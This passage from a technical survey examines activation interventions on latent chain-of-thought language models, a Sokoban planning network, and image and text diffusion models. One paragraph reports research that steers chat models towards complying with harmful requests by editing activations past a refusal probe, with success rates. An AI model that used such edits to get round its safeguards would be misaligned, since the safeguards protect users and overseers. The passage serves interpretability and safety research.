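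No dataset lists the correct content of a thought, so Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages. The model first learned to write out its reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with one or more thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. The loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so training rewards thoughts that help predict this text, even if they don't reproduce the steps they replaced. Hao and colleagues argue that a thought can encode several possible next steps at once, which would let the model explore several paths in parallel, as in a breadth-first search.

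CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, needs only one training stage, in which the same model plays two roles. As the teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it produces six thoughts and then the answer. The loss is

L = α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(match).

The first two terms measure how badly the student and teacher each predict their text. The third is the average absolute difference, across all layers, between the student's and teacher's hidden vectors at the token just before the answer. It adjusts only the student. Shen and colleagues leave the final reasoning step out of the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it.

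CODI, with GPT-2 as its base model, solved 43.7% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. GPT-2 solved 44.1% when it wrote out its reasoning and 19.1% when it answered directly, and Coconut solved 34.1%. The thoughts help, but they could do so by giving the model more computation without holding any intermediate results.

### Patching one thought at a time

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on arithmetic with known intermediate results. In the two-step version, the model receives x₁, x₂ and x₃ and has to compute

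s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1, and then s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1,

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13 and the answer is 16.

Linear probes could read s₂ from all six thoughts almost perfectly. To find out which thoughts affect the answer, Liang and Pan ran the model on two questions with the same x₃ but different values of s₂, and copied the activation at one position from the second run into the first. In a separate experiment, they let the answer token attend only to the question and one other position.

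| Position | Answer switches to the second question's after a swap here | Accuracy when the answer token can read only this position and the question |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |

Swapping the third thought still affected about half the answers. When the answer token could not read any of the thought positions, accuracy fell to 3.8%, so the model needs the thoughts for this task.

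Thought 5 holds s₂ in a form that the answer token can use about half the time, yet swapping thought 5 almost never changes the answer. Swapping the start marker changes most answers even though the answer token gets almost nothing directly from it, so the marker's influence must pass through the thoughts that follow.

### Why a readable thought can have no effect

A simple model roughly reproduces Liang and Pan's swap results. In this model, each thought copies s₂ from the one before, and the answer follows the majority of the six copies. Swapping thought 1 changes all six copies, swapping thought 2 changes five, and swapping thought 3 changes four. Swapping thought 5 changes only two, so the four original copies still determine the answer. A probe could nevertheless read s₂ perfectly from thought 5.

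If each thought recomputes s₂ from the question, a single swap changes only one of six copies, and even swapping thought 1 appears to have no effect. The measured effect of a thought therefore depends on whether later thoughts use the edited value or replace it. One could distinguish these cases by swapping thought 1 while holding thoughts 2 to 6 at their original values, and then swapping all six together.

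Timing works differently in Ouro, where removing concepts in the last loop alone did almost as much damage as removing them in three loops. Five earlier thoughts are still available after an edit to CODI's last thought, but no earlier copy of Ouro's state is available at the same token after an edit in the last loop.

Intervening on a thought can also have no effect because the thought never contained the relevant information. When Liang and Pan altered x₃, restoring the original thoughts corrected none of the answers, but restoring the activation at the answer token after the second layer corrected all of them. The answer token apparently gets x₃ directly from the question.

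An edit can leave the answer unchanged even when the model uses the edited value correctly. If x₃ is 10, for example, changing s₂ from 13 to 18 leaves the answer at 31, because only the remainder after division by 50 counts, and 130 and 180 both have a remainder of 30. Experimenters therefore need to choose pairs of values that lead to different answers, as Liang and Pan did for their swaps.

Liang and Pan think this merging also explains what the model does on longer problems. With four or more steps, they could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results from the thoughts. These results are often enough, because each merge makes the earlier history matter less. When the arithmetic used remainders after division by a prime such as 41, where multiplying by a nonzero number never merges two values, accuracy dropped sharply and they could no longer read even the last intermediate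 result. On 31-step problems, varying the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 did not make the model work through more of the steps in its thoughts. So we can't assume that the third thought performs the third step.

### Zeroing a thought and following the effect

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested Coconut and CODI versions of three models with up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers replaced one of six thoughts with zeros, let the model compute the rest, and measured how often the final answer changed. This rate reached 10% to 20% or more in several models on GSM8K, but mostly stayed below 10% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Replacing a thought in the middle often had the largest effect.

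A vector of zeros is an unusual input, so some of the changes may come from disrupting the model rather than removing information. Li and colleagues checked this in one CODI model by replacing thoughts with averages or adding noise to them instead. The absolute rates varied, but the same thoughts remained the most sensitive.

To measure how much each thought influenced later ones, they also zeroed a thought t, made the model answer at a later thought s, and recorded the change in its predicted probabilities. In written reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence was on the very next step. In the latent models, much more of it was on steps beyond the next one, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early thought to the last. Earlier steps stay in the context in both cases, so their availability alone doesn't explain the difference.

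An answer may be readable before the model has used all its thoughts. Li and colleagues stopped the models after each thought and asked for an answer. On the everyday-knowledge questions, the number solved levelled off after the first few thoughts, while on GSM8K it often kept rising until the sixth. They counted a question as solved if the model had been right at any stopping point so far, so the number can never fall and includes lucky early guesses. It shows when the correct answer first becomes available, but the model may later abandon that answer.

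### Swapping thoughts between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found much weaker effects in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, using either five Coconut thoughts or written reasoning. The researchers then swapped the thoughts or the written reasoning between questions.

Swapping the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, while swapping thoughts lowered it by at most 3.4 points. Swapping thoughts still changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, so the thoughts had some influence. Accuracy changed little because the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right mostly cancelled out.

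Zhang and colleagues also steered the models towards complying with harmful requests. They trained a probe to recognise such requests, then made the smallest change to the activations that brought the probe's estimate below a threshold. In LLaMA 3 8B, this worked 5% of the time on thoughts, 50% on written reasoning and 100% on all generated tokens. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates for thoughts and written reasoning were almost the same, at 10% and 12%. The difference was clearer when they steered the models towards a cheerful persona. The models showed the persona in 47% to 100% of cases after edits to the written reasoning, but edits to the thoughts barely changed the rate in any model.

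In a third test, Zhang and colleagues made some answer options correct more often than others, or added a passage full of clues to the answer. The Coconut models relied heavily on these shortcuts. They conclude from all three tests that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders and that the reasoning happens elsewhere.

This conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The researchers had trained the models to reason on synthetic logic puzzles, while many MMLU questions mainly test direct recall of facts. Written reasoning also often names an answer, so swapping it may simply point the model to a wrong option. And a model that relies on a shortcut may still use its thoughts, because the shortcut could affect the answer through them.

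### Thought positions without feedback

Coconut gives a model extra positions to compute at and a way to feed its output back. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, separated the two with a control called pause-as-thought. It goes through the same training stages as Coconut, but its thought positions contain fixed, learned tokens instead of vectors fed back from the previous position. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on GSM8K and ProsQA, then removed all the thoughts at test time. ProsQA is a task about finding paths through a graph of concepts, which Hao and colleagues designed to demonstrate Coconut's search.

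| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut needed its thoughts for arithmetic but not for ProsQA. Hao and colleagues had argued that it does breadth-first search, based on how it spreads probability over possible next nodes. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the control, which has no feedback. On GSM8K, they could also read correct intermediate results from the control's thought positions more often than from CODI's. So neither the probability pattern nor the readable intermediate results can show that feedback produces the search or the arithmetic.

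Removing the thoughts probably exaggerates their importance for arithmetic. Coconut scores 7.7% without them, well below the 19.1% that Shen and colleagues got from a GPT-2 trained to answer directly. Part of the drop may come from making the model work in a format it was no longer trained on. The mixed-stage version, which returned to other training stages 30% of the time, improved without thoughts. One likely reason is that it could still write out its reasoning, which the thoughts otherwise replaced. Recording what each model writes after the removal would test this explanation.

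To test the thoughts while they were present, Aswal and colleagues ran a model on a different question and copied in activations from its run on the original question. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts recovered none of the original behaviour. On GSM8K, restoring any single thought had a small effect, but in Coconut and CODI, restoring all of them recovered more than restoring the whole prompt. We would expect this if several thoughts hold overlapping information.

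They also looked for the directions in each thought to which the training loss was most sensitive. On GSM8K, removing these directions lowered accuracy, while removing an equal number of random directions had almost no effect. On ProsQA, removing the sensitive component had no effect, but multiplying it by a large factor changed many of Coconut's answers. A strong edit to a thought can therefore change the answer even when the task doesn't require that thought. Anyone who steers a thought successfully with a strong edit should also test removing it before concluding that the model normally uses it.

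### Do the thoughts carry the reasoning?

All four studies fit the view that thoughts matter for some arithmetic and much less for tasks that the model can solve directly from the question. Zhang and colleagues base their stronger claim on these directly solvable tasks. Aswal and colleagues describe the influence of thoughts as a matter of degree, which fits the results better, since even Zhang and colleagues changed some answers by swapping thoughts.

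The findings differ more on which thoughts matter. Liang and Pan found that editing the first two thoughts had the strongest effects, Li and colleagues often found the strongest effects in the middle, and Aswal and colleagues found that editing any single thought had little effect. These results may not conflict, because the models and tasks differ and the edits leave different information available to the other thoughts. Running all three kinds of edit on one model and one set of problems would show whether they conflict.

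Liang and Pan's swaps provide the best evidence that thoughts hold a usable intermediate result, but this evidence is limited to two-step problems in a very small model. On GSM8K, the evidence shows that the thoughts affect the answer, but not what they compute.

### How sampling treats an edit

In written reasoning, a small edit can leave the model's next token unchanged. Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1, or probabilities of 73% and 27%. An edit that adds 0.5 to the score for "no" changes these to 62% and 38%. If the model always picks the likelier token, it still writes "yes". If it samples with the same random number in both runs, the edit changes the token in only about 11% of cases. When the token stays the same, so does the next input, and the edit can affect later steps only through the keys and values that later layers stored for the edited token.

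In those 11% of cases, a small change in probability changes which word is chosen, and that word becomes part of the input to every later step. A continuous thought has no threshold that a change must cross, so both small edits and small errors carry through to later steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which choosing tokens makes precise computation possible but commits the model to one path, which risks an early mistake.

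Some useful information bypasses the tokens. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) copied attention-head outputs from a run with written reasoning into a run where the model answered directly. Copying single heads had little effect, but copying many together moved the model's predictions towards those of the reasoning run.

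### Correcting a false answer partway through

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, studied when a model settles on a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. Akarlar sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For example, when the model was asked to complete a sentence naming the capital of Myanmar, it sometimes correctly gave Naypyidaw and sometimes gave Yangon.

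Akarlar copied one layer's activation at the newest token from a correct run into a hallucinated run on the same prompt, and vice versa. Step 0 processes the prompt, and step 1 processes the first generated token. Patching layer 20 of a hallucinated run corrected it in 29.2% of trials at step 1, but in only 12.5% at step 3. In a separate series, patching more steps raised the correction rate from 12.5% for step 1 alone to 33.3% for steps 1 to 4. In the opposite direction, a single patch turned correct runs into hallucinated ones in 58% to 67% of trials, regardless of the step patched.

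Akarlar concludes that hallucination behaves like an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The text already generated could explain more simply why early correction works best. By step 1 the model has written its first token, and if that token begins "Yangon", the patch can't remove it. Each further token adds support for the wrong answer. A longer patch can keep counteracting this text, while a single patch has to overcome it at once. When Akarlar removed a hallucination direction during generation in a preliminary test, the model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps.

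However, there are too few trials to establish the timing. Each rate comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts, so the fall from 29.2% to 12.5% is from seven successes to three. The same patch, at layer 20 and step 1, appears in three parts of the study and corrected five, seven and three runs out of 24. Sampling the prompts again without the patch gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time.

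The corruption result has a more serious problem. At step 0, correct and hallucinated runs have processed only the same prompt, so their activations are identical and a patch changes nothing. Akarlar included step 0 in the comparison and reports similar corruption rates at all steps. If those rates include step 0, Akarlar counted more than half of the correct runs as corrupted after a patch that changed nothing. Much of the apparent corruption would then come from sampling a new continuation on prompts that the model usually gets wrong. Continuing correct runs from each step without a patch would measure this directly, but Akarlar's controls cover only correction.

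### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) redirected a recurrent network's sequence of actions by editing its plan. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck after a wrong push. Before each move, the network reads the board and runs its three layers three times. Its state carries over between moves, and each layer's state contains 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight board.

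Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations at each square to predict the direction from which the player would next enter the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both probes could also output "never". Across the whole board, the probes' outputs formed connected routes. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves, which gave the network 15 more iterations, these routes predicted the player's later actions better.

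To change a plan, the researchers added a probe's direction to the network's state at particular squares. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without an edit, the network chose the short route. At every move, they added the "never" direction to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they also added a direction pointing along it, until the player had taken the first step or push there. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route.

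| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random directions | Box's route | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions of about the same length had lower average success rates than the probe directions in every comparison, although their rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five attempts. Since the network also had to finish the puzzle, the edits must have left most of its ability to play intact. In the examples shown by Bush and colleagues, the probes decoded the long route from the edited state after four moves, which suggests that the network had formed a new plan around the edit.

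Because the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every move, the experiment doesn't show whether the network would keep the new plan without further edits. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, give reasons to expect either outcome. In the Sokoban network they studied, plans grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, which could rebuild the short route after a single edit. But the network also marks obstacles with negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps. A "never" edit might act like such an obstacle, so that the long route replaces the short one before the network can rebuild it. Researchers could test this by making the edit only before the first move and reading the plan after each later iteration.

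## At which denoising steps can an image be changed, and how?

An image diffusion model passes only the image from one step to the next, whereas the Sokoban network carries an edited hidden state into the next iteration. What an edit can change depends on how much noise remains in the image. The most direct evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, where edits could move objects in the early steps and change the style in the middle steps, but altered little beyond fine texture in the last steps.

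### Two routes from an edit to the finished image

If a and b are the amounts of clean picture and noise in the current image s, and a′ and b′ are the amounts after the step, the update rule from the first section becomes

s′ = (a′/a)·s + (b′ − a′b/a)·n.

An edit changes the next image directly through the current noise estimate n. If the edit changes n by Δ, the next image changes by (b′ − a′b/a)Δ, which is −0.47Δ for a step from a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 to a′ = 0.8 and b′ = 0.6. The edit also acts indirectly, because the next run of the network receives the changed image and may estimate different noise from it, even without another edit to its activations.

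The effect of a change δ in the image depends on how the network treats it. If the network treats δ as part of the picture, its noise estimate stays the same and the step multiplies δ by a′/a, or 1.33 in the example. If it treats δ as noise, the estimate rises by δ/b and the step multiplies δ by b′/b, or 0.75. Since a ends at 1 and b at 0, a change stays in the final image if the network treats it as picture and disappears if the network treats it as noise. The network can also build on a change, for example by turning a vague brown patch into a dog.

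Suppose an edit shifts every remaining noise estimate by the same Δ. Its direct contributions to the finished image add up to −(b/a)Δ, where b/a is the noise level when the edit begins. Starting the edit at a = 0.6 gives −1.33Δ, but starting it at a = 0.99 gives only −0.14Δ. Late edits therefore have little direct effect on the finished image, whichever direction they use.

Some methods use only one of these routes. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) edits the noisy image at specific steps, so its edits work only through the image the network receives. A model that generates an image in a single step has only the direct route, because the network doesn't run again on the result.

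### Editing the bottleneck early in the run

*Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) introduced an early method for editing activations. The models it edits use a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then expands it again, with skip connections that carry finer detail across. The method adds a direction to the activations at the bottleneck, where the grid is coarsest.

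Kwon and colleagues argue that an ordinary update would almost cancel such an edit, because shifting n moves the predicted clean image in one direction and the noise that the update adds back in the opposite direction. They therefore used the edited estimate for the clean image and the unedited estimate for the noise. With this asymmetric update, the edit changes the next image by −(a′b/a)Δ.

The cancellation is strong within a small step but doesn't carry over to a whole run. Moving from a = 0.6 to a = 0.8 in one step or in twenty equal increments of a, with the same Δ each time, gives these direct effects:

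| Steps | Ordinary update | Asymmetric update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.47Δ | −1.07Δ |
| 20 | −0.47Δ | −17Δ |

With the ordinary update, smaller steps make each contribution smaller, but the total stays the same. This fits a later finding in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) that bottleneck edits also worked with the ordinary update and that the asymmetric update amplified them. With the asymmetric update, the total grows with the number of steps, so the dose has to shrink. Kwon and colleagues learned their edits on 40-step runs and divided the dose by 25 for 1,000-step runs.

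They edited only an early interval of the denoising steps. At each step, they compared the predicted clean image with the finished image using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. They stopped editing when this distance fell to 0.33, because the prediction by then had nearly all the visual attributes of the final image. They used a longer interval for larger changes, such as turning a face into a Pixar character instead of making it smile. After the interval they denoised as usual, adding fresh random noise in the last steps to improve quality. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) restates this three-part schedule.

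The same direction produced the same change in different images, and scaling it controlled the strength. For facial attributes close to the training photographs, averaging the direction over images and then over steps barely changed the results. For these attributes, 80 participants preferred the bottleneck edits 95% of the time over those from DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. For attributes further from the training photographs, they preferred the bottleneck edits 63% of the time.

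### Guidance only in the middle steps

Most image generators already steer their own output through classifier-free guidance. The network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates:

n = n(without) + w·(n(with) − n(without)).

A weight w of 1 means no guidance. w was usually kept constant for the whole run, but *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) found that guidance was harmful in the early steps and largely unnecessary in the late ones.

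They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The largest model they tested, EDM2-XXL, scored 1.81 with its best constant weight, 1.2, and 1.40 with a weight of 2.0 at only six of 32 steps. By their formula for the noise levels, these are steps 18 to 23. A diffusion transformer improved from 3.04 to 2.40 when they guided 75 of its 250 steps.

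With strong guidance at high noise levels, the images for a prompt converged on a few similar compositions. In the middle steps, guidance made details crisper without this loss of variety. Gradually raising and lowering the guidance weight worked no better than switching guidance on and off.

When they halved or doubled the number of steps, the best interval stayed at the same noise levels, so a schedule can carry over to a run of another length if it is stated in noise levels rather than step numbers. They also switched guidance on or off at one step at a time. These tests consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that it builds up over consecutive steps. Testing single steps can therefore make a sustained intervention look safer than it is.

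### Adding a feature at a chosen place

Guidance pushes the whole image towards the prompt. To change one thing in one place, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a model that can generate an image in one to four steps. They chose four transformer blocks in its U-Net and decomposed the update that each block adds at every cell of a 16 × 16 grid. To add a feature with direction f, they changed the update u at cell (i, j) to

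u(i, j) + A(i, j)·f,

where the mask A is zero outside the chosen area and otherwise sets the dose. With the mask over a face, for example, a tiger-texture feature gives only the face stripes.

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs only on one-step generation, but they still explained much of the variance in four-step runs and in 20-step runs of the base model, SDXL. In SDXL, the set of active features stabilised quickly and then overlapped heavily from one step to the next. Many features can therefore be used for most of a run, as results from Yeung and colleagues' SAEs also suggested. However, high overlap doesn't show that adding a feature has the same effect at each step.

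SDXL Turbo normally runs without guidance, but SDXL uses it and so runs two passes, one with the prompt and one without. When Surkov and colleagues added the tiger feature to both passes, no tiger texture appeared, even at double strength. Adding it only to the pass with the prompt worked, and adding it there while subtracting it from the other pass worked best.

The guidance formula explains most of this. Suppose the feature changes a pass's noise estimate by Δ, and w is 7.5:

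| Feature added to | Change in the guided estimate | With w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| both passes | Δ | 1Δ |
| the pass with the prompt | wΔ | 7.5Δ |
| the pass with the prompt, and subtracted from the other | (2w − 1)Δ | 14Δ |

Making the same change in both passes still has an effect, but the change isn't amplified as everything in the prompt is. Subtracting the feature from the other pass may work better partly because it almost doubles the total change. A comparison with equal total changes would show whether the subtraction helps in any other way.

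Surkov and colleagues also varied the timing in 25-step SDXL runs. They added features starting at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 and continuing to the end, or only within a five-step window. Editing the whole run changed the image most, and starting later preserved more of the original. Features from a block associated with style took effect at later steps than features from a block associated with composition. These are judgements from example images, with no success rates reported.

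Removing an object worked less well than other edits. When Surkov and colleagues subtracted an object's features from its location, the object sometimes reappeared elsewhere in the image. This is probably because the model still received a prompt naming the object at every step, and the edit kept the object out of only one area.

### What settles when

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) ran the clearest test of timing in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step Stable Diffusion 1.4 run.

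The active features can be used to predict where each object named in the prompt will appear, which shows when the layout becomes readable. At the first step, when the predicted clean image still showed nothing recognisable, the regions predicted from the features already had an overlap of about 0.26 with the final ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of the run.

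They then edited the same bottleneck that Kwon and colleagues had used. To move an object, they added its features in one quarter of the image and subtracted them elsewhere. They tested this with ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, in each of the four quarters. To change the style, they added a cartoon, beach or painting feature across the whole image, and tested this on 1,000 prompts. They counted a style edit as successful if it made the image any more similar to the target, as measured by a model that compares images with text.

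| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Image closer to the target style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average gain in similarity to the style | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Visible change caused by the style edit (LPIPS) | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The early style edits changed the image most, but they mainly rearranged it and did not give it the intended style. The same kind of edit in the middle of the run changed the style and left objects in place. Late edits produced only small changes in texture. The 78% success rate for late edits overstates their effect, because any increase in the score counts as a success, and an edit with no meaningful effect might raise the score about half the time.

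The layout could be predicted at the first step, yet early edits could still override it in most cases. So an attribute can be predictable before it is fixed. Not everything in the image becomes fixed at the same step, either. In one example, adding book features to the top-left quarter in the middle of the run didn't move the large book that filled most of the picture, but it turned a teacup in that quarter into a book. By then, the model seems to have fixed where objects would be, but not fully what each one was.

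In the layout comparison, Tinaz and colleagues used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, each scaled by the size of the SAE activations. The middle edit may therefore have failed partly because it was much weaker. However, they report that it already distorted the image without moving the object, so low strength is less likely to be the whole explanation. The late stage also covers only 10 steps, compared with 20 for each of the others. A better test would give every stage the same number of steps and try the same range of strengths in each. The style edits had nearly equal strengths, so the advantage of the middle steps is more convincing there.

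Tinaz and colleagues think early layout edits had to be strong because information bypassed them through the skip connections and the unedited pass without the prompt. The skip connections are a plausible cause, but the unedited pass is less plausible because, under the guidance formula, editing only the pass with the prompt multiplies the edit's direct effect by the guidance weight w.

The timing agrees fairly well with the guidance experiments. For SDXL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose by eye to guide at noise levels between 5.42 and 0.28. Tinaz and colleagues' middle stage falls inside that range, running from about 2.3 to 0.6 with the standard noise schedule of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Early guidance reduces the variety of compositions, as expected if early steps decide the layout.

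### Steering larger image transformers

Newer image models often replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which treats patches of the image as tokens and has no narrow bottleneck. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) steers FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter transformer. FLUX.1 uses flow matching, so the network predicts the direction in which to move the noisy image rather than the noise in it. The sampler takes a short step in that direction and runs the network again, so an edit has the same two routes.

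Shabalin and colleagues added SAE features in chosen areas of the image during the first five of seven steps. Steering at all seven steps caused visible artifacts. Leaving the last two steps unsteered may allow the network to correct unnatural details. But steering at every step also adds more in total, so a weaker edit at all seven steps might have avoided the artifacts too. They don't report steering only in the middle or only at the end, so we can't tell from their result whether layout and style settle in the same order as in Stable Diffusion.

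Features in FLUX.1 also had to suit the prompt to change the image. An anime feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it relates to what earlier layers have represented.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, made the dose comparable across steps. At every step, they added one SAE direction to the tokens of the target object, such as a dress that should become red. They scaled it to a fixed fraction ρ of the typical activation size at that step:

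h ← h + ρ·R(t)·d,

where R(t) is the typical length of a token's vector and d has length 1. Without R(t), a constant addition would be relatively strong at steps with small activations and weak at steps with large ones. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found that the residual stream generally grows over the run.

Even with ρ held constant, some steps are more useful than others. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 brought the dress no closer to the target but nearly doubled the visible change outside the dress. Across 1,000 edits, they found that a single direction could achieve up to 86% of the gain from the full activation difference between the original and desired images. That figure depends on choosing the best strength for each image afterwards, so a user who has to set the strength beforehand should expect less.

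Xu and colleagues also took directions learned on SANA-Sprint, a one-step model, and used them on the multi-step model it was distilled from. Such pairs offer a simple way to study the two routes. One could apply the same direction at the same relative dose in the one-step model, then at single steps of the multi-step model, and measure how much later runs strengthen or remove the change.

### Editing the text instead

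All of these edits act on the denoiser, which produces the image. A text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors, which the denoiser receives at every step. Editing those vectors once therefore changes the conditioning for the whole run, like editing the encoded prompt in Huginn.

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained an SAE on the text encoder's activations. To steer a concept, they encoded a short description of it with the SAE, multiplied the active features by a positive or negative number, and added the result to the prompt's vectors. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, also steered a diffusion model through its text encoder.

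Kim and Ghadiyaram used this mainly to suppress nudity. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate of nude images fell from 17.8% to 0.36% on a standard set of inappropriate prompts. This was an easy test, because they had trained the SAE on prompts from the same set. On four sets of prompts designed to evade safety measures, the average rate still fell from 87% to 4%. A lasting edit to the condition can thus be very effective without targeting particular denoising steps.

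A text edit also avoids the problem of the two guidance passes, because it changes only the pass with the prompt, so guidance amplifies it fully. The same SAE can be used with several image models that share a text encoder. However, the text vectors don't correspond to places in the image, so this method can't put a texture on one face and leave another alone. It also can't directly change content that the denoiser adds without a cue from the text.

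The edit is the same at every denoising step by default, but one could give the denoiser the original text vectors for the early steps and the edited ones from the middle onwards, much as Yeung and colleagues switched whole prompts partway through a run. If Stable Diffusion still settles layout first, then style, then detail, a painting style introduced this way should change the look of the image and leave most objects where they were.

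## When should a text diffusion model be steered?

Masked text diffusion allows a sharper test of timing than image diffusion, because each token becomes permanent at a definite step. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, measured when a text's topic, sentiment and style take shape and concentrated their steering in those periods. For the same amount of control, this usually damaged the text less than steering equally at every step. Good timing may not explain the whole benefit, because their measure of timing has problems and some of their comparisons also changed the total amount of steering.

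### How a sentence fills in

To train a masked diffusion model, developers hide some of the tokens in each text and have the network predict them. In the usual scheme, which *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each text and hide every token with that probability. The network therefore practises on nearly complete texts, nearly blank ones and everything in between. When the trained model generates text, a six-word sentence might fill in like this:

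| After step | Text |
|---|---|
| 0 | — — — — — — |
| 1 | — keeper — — — — |
| 2 | — keeper — — — penalty |
| 3 | — keeper saved a — penalty |
| 4 | The keeper saved a late penalty |

After step 1, the sentence could still be about football, a zoo or a beehive. Once step 2 adds "penalty", the network gives "saved" a high probability and "fed" almost none. If step 2 had added "elephant" instead, the result might have been "The keeper fed a hungry elephant". A small push towards sport at step 2 can decide which of the two words is added. At step 4 only two words are still open, and steering them can't change "elephant" to "penalty".

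Training doesn't fix the order in which positions are filled, but the order strongly affects accuracy. In *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Dream-7B committed one token per step and solved 8% of school maths problems when it filled positions in random order, but 56% to 59% when it started with those it was most confident about. The model can therefore also be steered without touching its activations, by choosing which predictions become permanent, as in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026).

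Many models commit several tokens at once. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) reports batches of about 13 to 26 tokens in DiffusionGemma, a public model with 25 billion parameters. The choice of one token can't depend on the others in its batch, as with "saved" and "a" in step 3 above. Larger batches also leave fewer steps in which to intervene, and more words depend on each step.

### When does an attribute take shape?

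*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a single token's commitment as the first step from which its probability stays above 0.5. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that numbers settled first in LLaDA, at step 3.4 on average, followed by nouns (4.1), verbs (4.5), function words (4.9) and punctuation (5.0). The gaps are small, but the order suggests that a text's subject settles before its grammar.

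No single token carries the tone of a whole text, so Zhou and colleagues tracked SAE features instead. They studied two small models, MDLM and SEDD (124 million parameters each), and two larger ones, LLaDA (8 billion) and Dream (7 billion). For each attribute, they went through four stages:

1. They ran contrasting texts through the model, such as sports and business news, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens masked, and picked the features whose activity differed most.
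2. They generated 5,000 texts per model without steering and recorded the top 20 features at every step.
3. They kept the texts that a classifier confidently judged to have the attribute, and averaged the features' activity over them.
4. They divided the run into equal blocks and calculated each block's share of the total growth in activity, counting any decrease as zero.

For example, if the average activity rises from 0 to 6, 9, 10 and 10 over four blocks, the blocks' shares of the growth are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

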